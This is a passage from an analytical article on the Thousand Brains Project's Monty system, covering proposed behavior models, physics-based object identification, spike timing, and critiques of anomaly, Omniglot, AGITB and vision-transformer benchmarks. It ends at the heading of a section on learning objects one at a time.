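The project has built a first set of compositional objects and tracks Monty's performance on it in its benchmark documentation. In January 2026, the team was still discussing how to show the benefits of compositional models, and whether to write a paper about them or keep developing Monty, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026). The August revision of the theory paper lists learning compositional objects among the ideas that computational models have not yet tested. For now, the logo dataset seems to be more a tool for developing Monty than evidence for the theory.

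### A stapler closing

A mug with a logo still has a fixed structure. A stapler opens and closes, and a traffic light changes color without moving at all. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* proposes that each column has a second reference frame for such changes. The first stores features at locations, as before. The second stores only changes at locations, such as an edge that moves or a color that appears, along with their timing:

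behavior model = {(location, orientation, change, time), …}

The model of a traffic light's behavior might contain "red disappears" at the top and, at the same moment, "green appears" at the bottom. The model of a stapler's behavior might contain downward movement that is slow near the hinge and faster farther away.

When the sensor moves, both locations change by the same physical movement, but the column works out the pose of the object and the pose of the behavior separately. This would allow it to recognize a behavior on a new object. Suppose the column has learned closing from a stapler and then senses a waffle iron for the first time. Its object models don't fit, but the changes match those it learned, because one part swings towards another and points farther from the hinge move faster. The column can recognize the behavior at a different orientation and size and predict that the lid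 will meet the base. A system that stored the movement as part of its stapler model would have to learn closing again for each object with a hinge.

An object can also have several behaviors, as a coffee maker does with its lid, power switch and swinging basket. The project would handle these like logos, by linking each behavior to a place on the object.

In Monty, the mechanism would be much the same as for shapes. A sensor module would need to detect changes and mark them in its messages. The learning module would then compare these changes with its behavior models and update its hypotheses in the usual way. A sensor's own movement also changes its input, so the sensor module would have to distinguish this from movement of the object. Voting would matter more than for shapes, because one small sensor patch may not detect enough of a quick change before it ends. The modules would also need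 a common clock.

A harder problem arises after the column has recognized the behavior. Once the stapler is open, its upper arm is no longer where the object model places it, so the column's predictions for the arm will fail. The column would have to use the behavior to work out where the stored features have moved. The project listed this as a big open question and has discussed a possible solution, but that solution would make the two models less independent than the basic proposal suggests.

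The link to anatomy is also looser than it is for static objects. The project places changes in layer 3, since cells there respond mostly to moving edges, and suggests that a projection from the thalamus to the surface of the cortex supplies the timing. But in the theory, layer 3 already holds the object's code, which is supposed to stay the same while the input changes. Different cells could fill the two roles. The project calls parts of this mapping its current best guess and says the method doesn't depend on the mapping.

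So far, behavior models exist mainly as a design. The project's description covers what would need to be added to Monty, and Goria, writing in November 2026, knew of no implementation.

### Telling identical boxes apart by throwing them

Goria added a different kind of change to Monty, the motion of a rigid object through the air. Some objects look and feel the same but move differently, like a full and an empty bottle. Goria therefore extended an object's reference frame to include its velocity, the forces on it and the distribution of its mass. The program applies Newton's laws to every object and estimates each one's mass distribution from observed throws. An object's free flight shows where its center of mass is and how easily it turns about different axes, but not its total weight, because heavy and light objects fall alike.

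Each of Monty's hypotheses already specifies an object and a pose, so the program can calculate how that object should fly from that pose. It compares the result with the flight it observed:

change in evidence = −error² / (2 × tolerance²), but never below −10

The tolerance is the typical error for the throws that the program learned the objects from. A hypothesis loses 0.5 points for an error of that size and 4.5 points for an error three times as large. It loses at most 1 point for an ordinary touch, so one badly predicted flight can undo the support from several touches.

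The first experiment used four simulated boxes with identical surfaces, each 10 by 16 by 6 centimeters. Each box contained a hidden sphere with 30 percent of the total mass, placed off-center along one of the box's three axes or along a diagonal. The program learned each box from its label and eight throws. In each of 144 trials, it then sensed 40 points on one of the boxes, observed three flights of 0.9 seconds, and sensed 20 more points after each flight.

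Goria compared this version with unmodified Monty and with a separate physics module, which used the same laws but only read Monty's hypotheses from outside:

| System | Correct object | Correct object and pose |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Monty | 25% | 9% |
| Separate module, reading the hypotheses once | 68% | 58% |
| Motion as evidence inside Monty | 79% | 70% |
| Separate module, reading the hypotheses after every throw | 84% | 78% |

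Unmodified Monty did no better than guessing, so motion clearly helps. The advantage of building physics into Monty over using a separate module that read the hypotheses once is also unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). That module often failed because the correct hypothesis was missing from the list it received before the first throw. But the last row weakens the case for building physics into Monty, because the separate module did at least as well when it could read the hypotheses repeatedly, and it needed about 240 simulated flights per trial instead of 50,000. The benefit seems to come from combining motion with touch as new touches come in, wherever the program does it.

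Goria repeated the test with seven household shapes from the YCB set, each in four versions with different hidden masses. Over 1,008 trials, the extended Monty named the object correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the module that read the hypotheses once and 77 percent for the one that read them repeatedly. The extended version's accuracy ranged from 58 percent for a wood block to 94 percent for a toy drill.

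The built-in laws of motion also helped the physics program with unfamiliar objects. Goria trained a neural network on 4,000 simulated objects to predict where a thrown object would land. The network learned new objects faster than the physics program when those objects resembled the ones in its training set. When their hidden masses lay outside the training range, the network's error stayed at about 5 centimeters even after eight throws, while the physics program's error fell to 1.1 centimeters. The right built-in assumptions gave the physics program this advantage, but the programmer supplied them, so the program did not have to discover Newton's laws from experience.

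In the second experiment, the program received 40 unlabeled episodes of five throws each, without the number of boxes, which was four. It stored a single surface model, since the boxes looked the same. For each episode, it calculated whether one of its existing mass distributions or a new one explained the flights better. Before considering the flights, it assigned higher probabilities to distributions that had already explained many episodes, but it always left some chance for a new one, such as 1 in 10 after nine episodes.

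The program found the right number of boxes but put some episodes in the wrong groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its grouping scored 0.42 on average. It then went back over the stored episodes three times, splitting and merging groups, and reached 1.00 in all three runs. With these groups, it identified the box in every new test episode, and its predictions of where the box would land were off by an average of 0.64 centimeters, compared with 4.37 centimeters for a single model of all the boxes. Correcting the groups depended on keeping old episodes and processing them again, which is also a common remedy for forgetting in neural networks.

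The same method failed on household shapes. For the mustard bottle, the program produced nine versions instead of four, and its groups scored only 0.19. The hidden mass moved the center of mass by a few millimeters along the bottle's shortest axis, and one episode could measure it only to within about that distance. Even with labels, the program identified only 55 percent of the bottle's test episodes.

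Both experiments used points sampled from the objects' surfaces instead of Monty's simulated camera, and in the main tests the simulator supplied the exact motion. When Goria added noise to the tracking of the boxes, the extended version fell to 60 percent and the module that read the hypotheses once fell to 52 percent, but 48 trials are too few to establish a difference between them. The method also covers only rigid objects, so it can predict how a closed stapler will tumble but not how it will open.

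### Does the order of touches matter?

The project plans to use timing for behaviors, but Monty doesn't use it for static objects. In *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference*, Bose (2026) argues that this wastes information. If a finger moves over a smooth surface, a curve and then an edge, Monty ends with the same evidence as if the finger had touched them in reverse order. Bose proposes to replace Monty's lists of numbers with short bursts of spikes, in which the cell that responds most strongly fires first. A learning rule would strengthen the connection from one cell to another when the first fires just before the second, so the connections would come to reflect the usual direction of travel. The time between bursts would indicate how far the sensor had moved.

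To test the idea, Bose simulated two objects with the same three features in opposite orders. After 50 training sweeps over each object, the spiking method was correct in all 400 test sweeps, while a method that only added up the features was correct in 51.2 percent, no better than chance. With the strongest noise, the figures fell to 79.2 and 48 percent.

The comparison provides little evidence about Monty, because the losing method ignored locations. Monty uses them, so it could tell a smooth patch to the left of an edge from one to the right, as long as it knew which way up the object was. The simulated objects are also a doubtful test, because a strip with smooth, curved and sharp parts becomes the reverse strip when turned around, and Monty should recognize the two as the same object. Similarly, a finger can run along the handle of the same mug in either direction, and a method that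 depends on direction would have to learn both routes.

Spike timing might still be useful on chips designed to process spikes, or if Monty's location measurements were poor. But the proposed distance measure assumes the sensor's speed is known, and Bose expects the measure to work less well on strongly curved surfaces. Bose has not yet tested the method on Monty's YCB benchmark.

### From objects to ideas

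Hawkins also claims that the neocortex uses the same mechanism for abstract thought. In *A Thousand Brains*, he argued that the neocortex stores all knowledge at locations in reference frames, and that thinking means moving from one location to another. Hawkins and colleagues add that language and music are compositional, like physical objects. Words consist of syllables, which consist of letters, just as a bicycle has wheels and a wheel has spokes.

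Most of the support comes from brain imaging. Several studies have found grid-like signals in people thinking about nonspatial relationships, such as positions in a social hierarchy. Hawkins and colleagues give particular weight to the parietal study mentioned earlier, because the signal there reflected where colored circles lay within a larger object. But they write in their paper that there is "no conclusive evidence" that all columns have reference frames for objects. They also write that their main claims could still hold if the neocortex has no grid cells, since another mechanism might do the same job. This is reasonable, but it makes the general claim harder to refute.

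Having a map also doesn't guarantee being able to reason with it. Path integration works on a mug because moving three centimeters up and then three centimeters down always leads back to the same point. In a family tree, a step up to a parent and then a step down to a child may lead to a sister instead. Many ideas have no obvious distances or directions, and a sentence such as "no mug has two handles" doesn't describe an arrangement of parts. The theory would have to explain what counts as a movement in such cases and how the brain learns the rules for combining movements.

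Monty can't yet help answer this. Its published tests involve physical objects and written characters. The Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), a question-and-answer session about the program's future, included the question of how to extend Monty to abstract thought and planning. Large language models already hold conversations and solve mathematical problems, although nobody built reference frames for objects or ideas into them. They may learn something similar during training, but a machine evidently doesn't need cortical columns to use language.

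## What the benchmarks measure and why

Hawkins thinks people should judge whether a system is intelligent by how it works inside, not by its score on tasks, so for him a language model's ability to hold a conversation doesn't settle the question. Yet Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project have both built benchmarks that consist of tasks. This is consistent with his view only if the benchmarks test something other than whether a system is intelligent.

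### Judging a system by its inner workings

Hawkins explained his criterion in a post in *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?*, a thread on the project's forum. He compared being intelligent to being a computer. A toaster and a laptop have very different abilities, but both contain a computer, because both have a processor and a memory that the processor can read and change. Both are also universal Turing machines, which means that they could carry out any computation if they had enough time and memory. In the same way, Hawkins would call a machine intelligent if it has four properties:

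- It senses the world directly.
- It moves its sensors, both to learn and to recognize things.
- It acts on the world to achieve goals.
- It stores its knowledge in reference frames that capture the structure of the world.

Intelligent machines could then range from small and limited ones to superhuman ones.

In the same post, Hawkins agreed with the AI researcher François Chollet that specific tasks are the wrong measure of intelligence, but they seem to disagree about what to measure instead. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He wants better tasks, and built a test called ARC in which a system has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few pairs of colored grids. Hawkins, who wants to look inside the system, called it "too fuzzy" to define intelligence as the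 ability to learn new things, because many types of systems could do so inconsistently.

The comparison with computers has a weakness. Mathematicians have proved that any universal computer can do whatever any other can, given enough time and memory, so knowing that a machine is one is useful. Nobody has proved anything similar about reference frames, so we can infer little about what a system can learn to do from the fact that it has them.

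Hawkins's criterion could also exclude a capable system by definition. A program without a body that could do everything a team of engineers does at a desk, and could learn a new subject from a few pages, would still fail if it had no sensors to move. Yet a robot vacuum cleaner that maps an apartment as it drives arguably meets all four conditions. Hawkins could accept both results, since he allows for very limited intelligent machines. But then "intelligent" would describe a type of design, and people would still need another way to find out what a system can do.

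The criterion is also hard to apply to neural networks. A programmer can point to the reference frames in Monty's code, but in a trained network someone would have to search for them among the weights. Hawkins said in *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, that as far as he knew, no deep-learning method represented knowledge in reference frames. People don't design reference frames into these networks, but only experiments can show whether training produces something equivalent.

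Hawkins has also supported a test of behavior. *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), which he wrote with 26 others, proposes an "embodied Turing test" that an artificial animal would pass by dealing with its surroundings as skillfully as a real one. The test is more a research goal than a finished benchmark, and Hawkins's own four conditions have no scoring rule.

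Task benchmarks are still clearly useful on Hawkins's view. In the interview, he also predicted that AI based on the theory would learn new things from a few experiences, keep what it already knew, and use little power. These are claims about performance, which benchmarks can test. Tests are also needed to show whether Monty's reference frames help, because inspecting the system can only show that it has them.

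### Early warnings in streams of data

Numenta released its best-known benchmark, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, in 2015, years before work on Monty began. It tests whether a program can notice unusual events in a stream of measurements, such as the temperature of a machine that is about to fail. *Evaluating Real-Time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) describes the benchmark's 58 data files, most of which contain real measurements. The program has to judge each reading before it sees the next, and developers can't tune it separately for each file. The first 15 percent of a file doesn't count towards the score, which gives the program time to learn what is normal.

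Numenta's entry used the sequence memory described earlier, in which cells predict the next input. The entry raised an alarm when its predictions failed more often than usual. The benchmark therefore tested an ability central to Numenta's theory, and Numenta had a good idea of what its method could do before it chose the rules.

The scoring rule rewards early detection. It places a window around each anomaly that people have labeled. In a file with 4,000 readings and two anomalies, each window covers 200 readings. The first alarm in a window earns

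credit = 2 / (1 + e⁵ʸ) − 1

where *y* rises from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end. An alarm at the start earns 0.99 points, one in the middle earns 0.85, and one at the very end earns nothing. A missed anomaly costs 1 point. Under the standard settings a false alarm costs at most 0.11, so nine of them are about as bad as one miss. The benchmark then rescales the total so that a program that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect program gets 100.

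In results Numenta published in 2017, its own method scored highest, at 70.1. An outside entry scored 69.9, a detector from Twitter 47.1, and random alarms 11. The first two scores are too close to show that one method was better, but both were far ahead of several tools companies were using at the time.

Singh and Olinsky later pointed out gaps in the benchmark's data and scoring in *Demystifying Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2017). They also tested five leading detectors, including Numenta's, and judged that none was good enough for large-scale industrial use. Each scoring window extends to both sides of the label, so an alarm before the labeled event earns more than an alarm at the event itself. This makes sense for a machine that shows early signs of failure, but it also rewards lucky early alarms when an event is sudden.

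The labels are a more serious problem. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress* (2020), Wu and Keogh examined a file of New York taxi demand with five labeled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and Christmas. They found several unlabeled days that were about as unusual, such as Labor Day. A detector that correctly flagged Labor Day would lose points. With labels like these, a difference of a few points between two good detectors may only show which one happens to agree with the labelers.

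### What Monty's standing tests record

The Thousand Brains Project mainly uses its benchmarks to check its own program, Monty. According to *tbp.monty*, the project's introduction to the code, the team reruns a set of experiments after every functional change and updates the published results. This shows whether a change that speeds up recognition, for example, also makes it less accurate. The main experiments use the YCB objects, as did the tests by Leadholm and colleagues described earlier, and measure whether Monty identifies both the object and its pose. The project has since added the mugs with logos.

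Monty's log for each trial includes whether the answer was right, the number of steps, the time taken, the rotation error, the evidence for the leading hypothesis and the average prediction error. It also includes how often Monty tried to move the sensor to a chosen goal and how often it succeeded. Wrong answers fall into different categories. Monty may settle confidently on the wrong object, reject every object it has learned, or run out of steps while several candidates remain. The difference would matter for a robot, because being undecided could prompt it to take another look, while being confidently wrong would not.

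When Monty learns without labels, accuracy is harder to define because Monty assigns its own labels to objects. The project therefore reports the average number of objects per model and the average number of models per object, both of which would ideally be 1. Both are needed because either one can be 1 even when Monty has learned badly. Suppose Monty sees ten objects ten times each. If it put everything into a single model, each object would have one model, but that model would contain ten objects. If it started a new model every time, each model would contain one object, but each object would have ten models.

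Even the ideal average of 1 object per model isn't always right. In *Some Questions from the Documentation*, a forum thread, Clay noted that merging several objects into one model can be useful, for instance to learn what hot-air balloons look like in general. A higher average could therefore mean that Monty has confused two objects or that it has formed a sensible category, and someone has to look at the merged objects to tell which.

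The current tests also leave out one of Hawkins's four conditions. Monty moves its sensor, but it doesn't yet change anything in the world to achieve a goal. The Thousand Brains Project expects that its planned dinner-table dataset could later test this, because a system could rearrange the plates and cutlery itself.

### Real images and ultrasound

Most of Monty's published accuracy figures come from simulation, so tests with real sensors are especially informative. The team developed the first such test, a live demonstration, in a week. In the Thousand Brains Project's *Monty's First Live Demo in the Real World* (2023), Monty recognized real objects using models it had learned in simulation. An iPad took a still picture with depth information, and Monty moved a small patch over the picture as if it were moving a sensor.

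The team then fixed some bugs, which improved the results, and turned the demonstration into a set of benchmarks. The benchmarks include bright and dark scenes, a hand covering part of the object, and several objects touching each other. These conditions are much closer to those in a kitchen than a single object in empty space is. The team is not yet satisfied with Monty's performance in such scenes.

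Ultrasound shows more clearly how much can go wrong between simulation and reality. The Thousand Brains Project's *ultrasound perception*, a separate collection of code and data, lists three experiments on real ultrasound readings:

| Source of the models | Readings used for recognition | Correct object | Average steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ultrasound, dense | Real, sparse | 80% | 24.2 | 5.3 s |
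| Simulation | Real, sparse | 30% | 40.8 | 10.4 s |
| Simulation | Real, dense | 60% | 200 | 48.9 s |

With sparse readings, accuracy was 50 percentage points lower when Monty had learned the objects in simulation. Denser readings doubled the accuracy of the models learned in simulation, but recognition then took almost five times as many steps. All three accuracies are multiples of ten, which suggests that there were few trials, so the exact differences may not mean much. But the drop is large enough that it's risky to assume Monty's scores on simulated YCB objects would carry over to a robot. The comparison also shows that Monty can learn directly from an unusual sensor, as Monty's developers hoped when they designed a message format that doesn't depend on cameras.

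### Characters from a single example

Omniglot tests whether a system can learn a new written character from very few examples. The dataset contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people, and records the path of the pen as well as the finished image. In the best-known task, a system sees one drawing of each of 20 unfamiliar characters from the same alphabet, then has to match a second person's drawing to one of the 20. People get this wrong about 4.5 percent of the time.

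In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed three years of research on Omniglot, a dataset of characters they had released with five tasks: recognizing a character, breaking it into strokes, drawing new examples of it, inventing new characters in the style of a given alphabet, and inventing new characters freely. They wanted one model to do all five, as people can. Researchers made good progress on recognition but much less on the other tasks, and many used easier versions of the recognition test. For example, some mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart than characters from the same one. High scores on Omniglot can therefore come from tests of very different difficulty.

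The project chose Omniglot partly because its pen paths give Monty a natural way to move. Monty's sensor follows the strokes and records a small patch of the image at each point. The path also shows where each stroke begins and how the strokes cross, which is information that a system working from the finished image doesn't have. Monty still performs poorly when handwriting varies, for the reasons given earlier.

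Monty should at least recognize the same drawing when someone turns it, because it works out an object's rotation as part of recognizing the object. In January 2026, Taegeon Park, an undergraduate researcher, reported in the forum thread *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests* that in a first test Monty recognized upright characters in about four steps but failed on every rotated one. Clay found several problems with the settings. After Park corrected them and made sure that the pen paths lined up with the rotated images, the results improved but were still poor.

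Park then tested Monty on Korean characters rotated in steps of 15 degrees, with a different character at each angle. Monty named 8 of 25 correctly, and 7 of 9 in a shorter test with steps of 45 degrees. Park suspected that the errors came from the images. The strokes are very thin, and rotating a grid of pixels by an angle like 15 degrees gives them jagged edges, which could disturb Monty's measurements of their direction and curvature.

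Clay suggested another explanation. If Park was still using a setting called "uniform", Monty was only testing rotations in steps of 45 degrees, so it could not have tested 15 or 30 degrees. With the normal setting, Monty isn't limited to a fixed list of rotations.

The detailed results fit Clay's explanation well. In the 15-degree test, Monty was right for 6 of the 9 angles that are multiples of 45 degrees, but for only 2 of the other 16. At each of those 16 angles, the nearest rotation on the list is off by 15 degrees. Path integration with the wrong rotation leads to the wrong place. For a point 40 pixels from where the sensor started, the error is

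2 × 40 × sin(7.5°) ≈ 10 pixels

In the settings Park posted, Monty searched for stored points within a distance of 5, apparently in pixels, so it would have missed the right point. Whenever Monty correctly named a character at a multiple of 45 degrees, it also detected the right angle. The log lists large rotation errors for those characters that were turned, but apparently only because the program compared the detected angle with zero instead of the true rotation.

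However, nobody in the thread confirmed the explanation by running the test again with the normal setting. The list of rotations includes 90 and 270 degrees, so it can't explain why Monty failed on all four characters turned by those angles in these two tests, two at each angle. Jagged edges are also an unlikely cause, because a quarter turn maps a square grid of pixels onto itself. Those four characters may have been hard ones, but finding out would require testing every character at every angle.

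Park's results are better evidence about one configuration than about the theory. They also show how much a score can depend on a setting that an outside user could easily get wrong. Publishing 8 out of 25 as "Monty's accuracy on rotated characters" would have been misleading, even though Monty did give those answers.

### Twelve tests with ten bits

In *AGITB*, Matej Šprogar (2026) of the University of Maribor in Slovenia proposed a very different brain-inspired benchmark, the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed. It draws on the idea in Hawkins's *On Intelligence* that intelligence means finding structure in data in order to predict it. But the benchmark is Šprogar's own, and it doesn't require movement or reference frames.

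A system receives an input of ten bits, predicts the next input, then receives the real one and adjusts itself. The bits have no stated meaning, so each could stand for a pixel, a sound frequency or anything else. Most sequences have seven steps, and in the main tests no bit may be on twice in a row, because a neuron has to recover briefly after it fires. For a single bit, 34 of the 128 possible seven-step patterns follow this rule. Ten bits therefore allow 34¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, different sequences, far too many to memorize in advance.

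AGITB has no accuracy score. Most of its tests compare copies of the same system that have had different experiences:

| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Uninformed start | Begin in the same state every time, with no knowledge of its environment |
| 2. Determinism | Always change in the same way after the same inputs |
| 3. Trace | Never return to an earlier internal state |
| 4. Time | End in a different state if two sequences swap places |
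| 5. Refractory period | Learn a repeating sequence only if no bit is on twice in a row |
| 6. Saturation | Eventually fail to learn something new, but always be able to learn a two-step sequence |
| 7. Temporal adaptability | Learn sequences of different lengths |
| 8. Content sensitivity | Take longer to learn some sequences than others of the same length |
| 9. Context sensitivity | Learn a sequence faster or slower depending on past experience |
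| 10. Denoising | Predict the original version of a corrupted input better than a constant guess |
| 11. Generalization | Predict the unseen part of a sequence better than chance |
| 12. Real-time operation | Update itself within a fixed time, however much it has learned |

A system must pass each of the twelve tests 5,000 times. Šprogar claims that passing all twelve requires something current AI lacks, but acknowledges that narrow programs can pass individual tests and that passing all of them would not prove that a system is intelligent.

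So far, there is little experimental evidence for this. Šprogar writes that no artificial system has passed, but gives no table of which systems took which tests. Large language models fail the first test by definition, because their developers train them before anyone uses them. Šprogar also argues that they fail the third, because they lose information that no longer fits into their input. In the one experiment on current AI, Šprogar asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to write programs that would pass, and none of the programs did. Šprogar doesn't name the versions, and newer models are much better at programming, so this result may well be out of date.

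People don't clearly pass the tests either. Šprogar acknowledges that an adult brain fails the first test because it is full of knowledge, but argues that the cortex could meet this condition before it receives any sensory input, and that people show abilities similar to those in the other tests. The second claim is plausible for noticing patterns and recovering from errors, but nobody has measured it.

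Some of the tests also reward resemblance to neurons more than ability. A system would fail the fifth test, for example, if it could learn sequences in which a bit stays on for two steps. A program without any intelligence could pass the third test by counting its inputs, which would make every internal state different.

The strict pass rule might even fail a system that does exactly what Šprogar asks. In each trial of the speed test, AGITB compares a blank copy with an experienced one and reports a slowdown if the difference is significant at the 0.1 percent level. By chance, this should happen about once in 1,000 trials even if the system's speed never changes. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing all 5,000 is only

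0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Testing systems that at least fit the format would be more informative. One is a neural network that always starts from the same untrained weights and updates them after every input. Šprogar objects that random starting weights already contain hidden structure and that networks depend on an external training procedure, but a developer could include that procedure in the system. Another is Numenta's sequence memory, which takes patterns of active and inactive bits and learns continuously. Šprogar reports no results for either. Monty would need a different input format, and it would probably fail the speed test because it must check more hypotheses as it learns more objects.

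AGITB has the same weakness as Hawkins's criterion. If a system fails because it was pretrained, the result doesn't show how well it can learn. It would be more useful to remove the first test and compare how quickly pretrained and untrained models learn new ten-bit sequences. The pretrained model might do better because it has learned general ways of finding patterns, or it might do no better.

### What makes a benchmark informative

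A benchmark is better evidence if its designers choose the tasks before they know the results. Monty's standing tests can't fully meet this condition, because the team sees the scores after each change and keeps the changes that improve them. Over several years, Monty could get better at recognizing these objects without getting much better at recognizing objects in general. Using the YCB set reduces the problem somewhat, because other researchers chose the objects. A stronger check would be to test Monty on objects that the team doesn't see until it has finalized the code and settings.

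A benchmark is less likely to favor its designers' own method if outsiders enter it too. When Numenta opened its anomaly benchmark to others, one outside entry almost matched Numenta's method. Monty's standing tests compare it only with its own earlier versions, although outsiders have begun to run Monty, as Goria did in a different simulator. The people who know a system best should also be able to check its settings before anyone publishes a score. Otherwise, the result may depend on a mistake like the one Clay suspected in Park's test.

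Methods tested on a benchmark also need to be compared with strong alternatives. Beating random guesses proves very little, and even a respectable method may be the wrong comparison. Wu and Keogh found that a single line of code could solve many of the problems in another popular collection of anomaly data, so a high score there was little evidence that an advanced method was better. For Monty, the obvious comparisons include established robotics methods that match a new three-dimensional scan to stored ones. If such a method did as well with the same measurements, Monty's success would owe more to good geometry than to anything specific to the Thousand Brains theory.

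Finally, each system should receive the same information. Jim Rutt proposed a test of this kind for driving when he interviewed Hawkins and Clay on The Jim Rutt Show. An AI system would get only as much driving data as a 17-year-old has gathered as a passenger and from watching traffic, followed by two weeks of practice. Rutt expected language models and similar systems to fail, and Clay agreed that deep networks were not the solution. The test is a good idea, but limiting only the driving data would be unfair, because the teenager has also spent 17 years learning how objects move, how people behave and what roads are for.

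Comparisons with Monty need the same care, because its simulated camera supplies exact depth and its training includes the true rotation of every view. A system trained on ordinary photographs would have to infer each object's shape from light and shadow, so if Monty learned faster, its reference frames might not be the reason.

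## Monty compared with vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving a vision transformer (ViT) depth as well as color. They trained it on the same 77 household objects in the same rotations as Monty, then compared how many views each system needed, how much each forgot when learning objects one at a time, and how much computation each used. The Thousand Brains Project's boldest claims about Monty are based on these three comparisons.

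### The same views for both systems

The main ViT in the experiments has 86 million weights and cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches. It came pretrained on 14 million labeled photographs in more than 21,000 categories. Those photographs have no depth, so Leadholm and colleagues added a fourth input channel next to red, green and blue, and started its weights at the average of the three color channels. They also replaced the output layer, so that the network would give an object's rotation as well as its name. Training then reduced a combined error:

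total error = naming error + λ × rotation error

The rotation error is the angle between the predicted and the true rotation, and λ sets its weight. Raising or lowering λ worsened performance on one of the two tasks, so the researchers left it at 1.

The training set had 14 pictures of each object, or 1,078 in total, each showing the whole object on a black background. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained network, training it further on this set for 25 passes and allowing all of its weights to change. They trained a second ViT of the same design from random weights for 75 passes. For the test, they chose five new rotations per object that were far from the training rotations.

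For these comparisons, Monty used a camera that could tilt but not move around the object, and it couldn't use its hypothesis-testing policy. Like the ViT, it never saw the far side of an object during a test. These limits handicap a system designed to move, but they make the comparison fairer to the ViT. The researchers also left out the sensor noise used in earlier tests because they saw no equivalent way to add it to both systems.

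The ViT was also a serious baseline. Leadholm and colleagues held back a fifth of the training pictures and used them to tune the learning rate, the number of passes and several details of the design. They tried freezing most of the network and adding more output layers, but neither helped. But the held-back pictures came from the same 14 rotations as the rest, so they couldn't tell from the tuning which settings would work best for new rotations.

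### Learning from one view or eight

After one view of each object, Monty named about 50 percent of the test objects correctly, compared with about 30 percent for the ViT trained from scratch. Guessing would be right 1.3 percent of the time. After eight views per object, or 616 in all, Monty reached 88 percent. Only the pretrained ViT learned about as quickly as Monty.

Monty's result after one view is impressive because the new rotations can show sides of an object that Monty has never sensed. Leadholm and colleagues attribute the result partly to the objects' symmetry. The back of a can curves in the same way as the front, so a model of the front fits the back too. Monty can use this symmetry even when the can is at an odd angle, because it works out the rotation from the first patch.

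The researchers also trained a ViT from scratch with a single pass through the pictures, and it never did much better than guessing. They describe it as the only ViT that received the same amount of data as Monty. This is an odd way to count, because the network trained with 75 passes received the same pictures and reused them. Monty also reuses its stored points whenever it recognizes something. The single-pass result mostly shows that a network trained in small steps needs many steps. That would matter for a robot that had to discard each observation after learning from it once, but Monty keeps its observations.

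Naming was only half of the task. After eight views, Monty's mean rotation error was 46 degrees, which looks much worse than the median errors of a few degrees in the earlier tests. Those tests used 14 views, but the choice of average also matters. If three quarters of Monty's answers were off by 2 degrees and the rest had the object exactly backwards, the median error would be 2 degrees, but the mean would be

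0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 180 = 46.5 degrees

Errors of this kind are plausible because a cracker box turned halfway around has the same shape, and a mismatch in color can't lower the evidence for a hypothesis in Monty's scoring rule. A random rotation would be off by about 126 degrees on average, so 46 degrees is far better than chance, but someone designing a robot to grasp a mug by its handle would need to know how often Monty's estimate is badly wrong.

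The pretrained ViT did poorly on rotation. When it was trained on fewer than 32 views per object, Leadholm and colleagues often couldn't find settings that reduced its error. This is Monty's clearest win over a pretrained network, but some of it may come from the test itself.

### Why rotation was so hard for the ViT

During training, all 77 objects appeared in the same 14 rotations. The network could therefore do well at predicting rotation by choosing among those 14, but none of them was correct in the test.

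Developers would normally deal with this by augmentation, which means making extra training pictures by altering the existing ones. If someone turns a picture by 30 degrees, the correct rotation for the new picture follows from the old one:

new rotation = (30° turn about the line of sight) × old rotation

Data augmentation could have turned each of the 1,078 pictures into dozens of others with correct labels, without showing the network another side of any object. Leadholm and colleagues left it out so that both systems would receive the same data. But Monty doesn't need augmentation, because its programmers built the geometry of rotation into its formulas. A network has to learn that geometry from examples, which augmentation usually supplies. Without augmentation, the comparison still fairly tests how much Monty's built-in geometry helps, but it is weaker evidence of what a ViT can learn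 from 14 views.

Symmetric objects cause another difficulty. Suppose the training set shows a plain bowl from the front, left, back and right. The four pictures are identical, but their labels are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Whatever turn the network gives as its answer, its average error over the four pictures is 90 degrees. At 30 degrees, for example, the errors are

(30 + 60 + 150 + 120) / 4 = 90 degrees

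When Monty lists several rotations for a symmetric object such as a bowl, only the best one is scored, so its error could be close to zero. Leadholm and colleagues describe no such allowance for the ViT, which has to give a single answer. Bowls, cans, balls and cups would therefore raise the ViT's error, at least where a label or handle doesn't show which way the object is turned. Scoring both systems by how well the object lines up with itself after the predicted rotation would remove this difference. The researchers already used such a measure, the Chamfer distance, to check the symmetries Monty reported.

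The choice of network probably mattered too. The ViT was originally trained to give a chair the same name from every angle, which required little information about the angle in its final layers. *Large Vision Models can solve mental rotation problems* (2025) compares four families of vision transformers, layer by layer, on pictures of block figures and tabletop scenes from different viewpoints. The early and middle layers represented the rotated scenes well, but most of the models lost this information towards the end. The newer DINOv3 family was the exception. In the comparison with Monty, a new layer at the end of an older kind of ViT produced the rotation answer. Fine-tuning could in principle have restored the lost information, since it could change all the weights, but 1,078 pictures are not many for that purpose.

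Finally, the researchers calculated rotation errors only for objects that a system had named correctly, which is sensible because a rotation means little if the object is wrong. But a system with low accuracy is then judged on fewer objects, and probably easier ones, so rotation errors aren't directly comparable between systems with very different accuracy. The pretrained ViT named about as many objects correctly as Monty, so this can't explain much of the gap between their rotation errors.

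### Seventy-seven objects, one at a time

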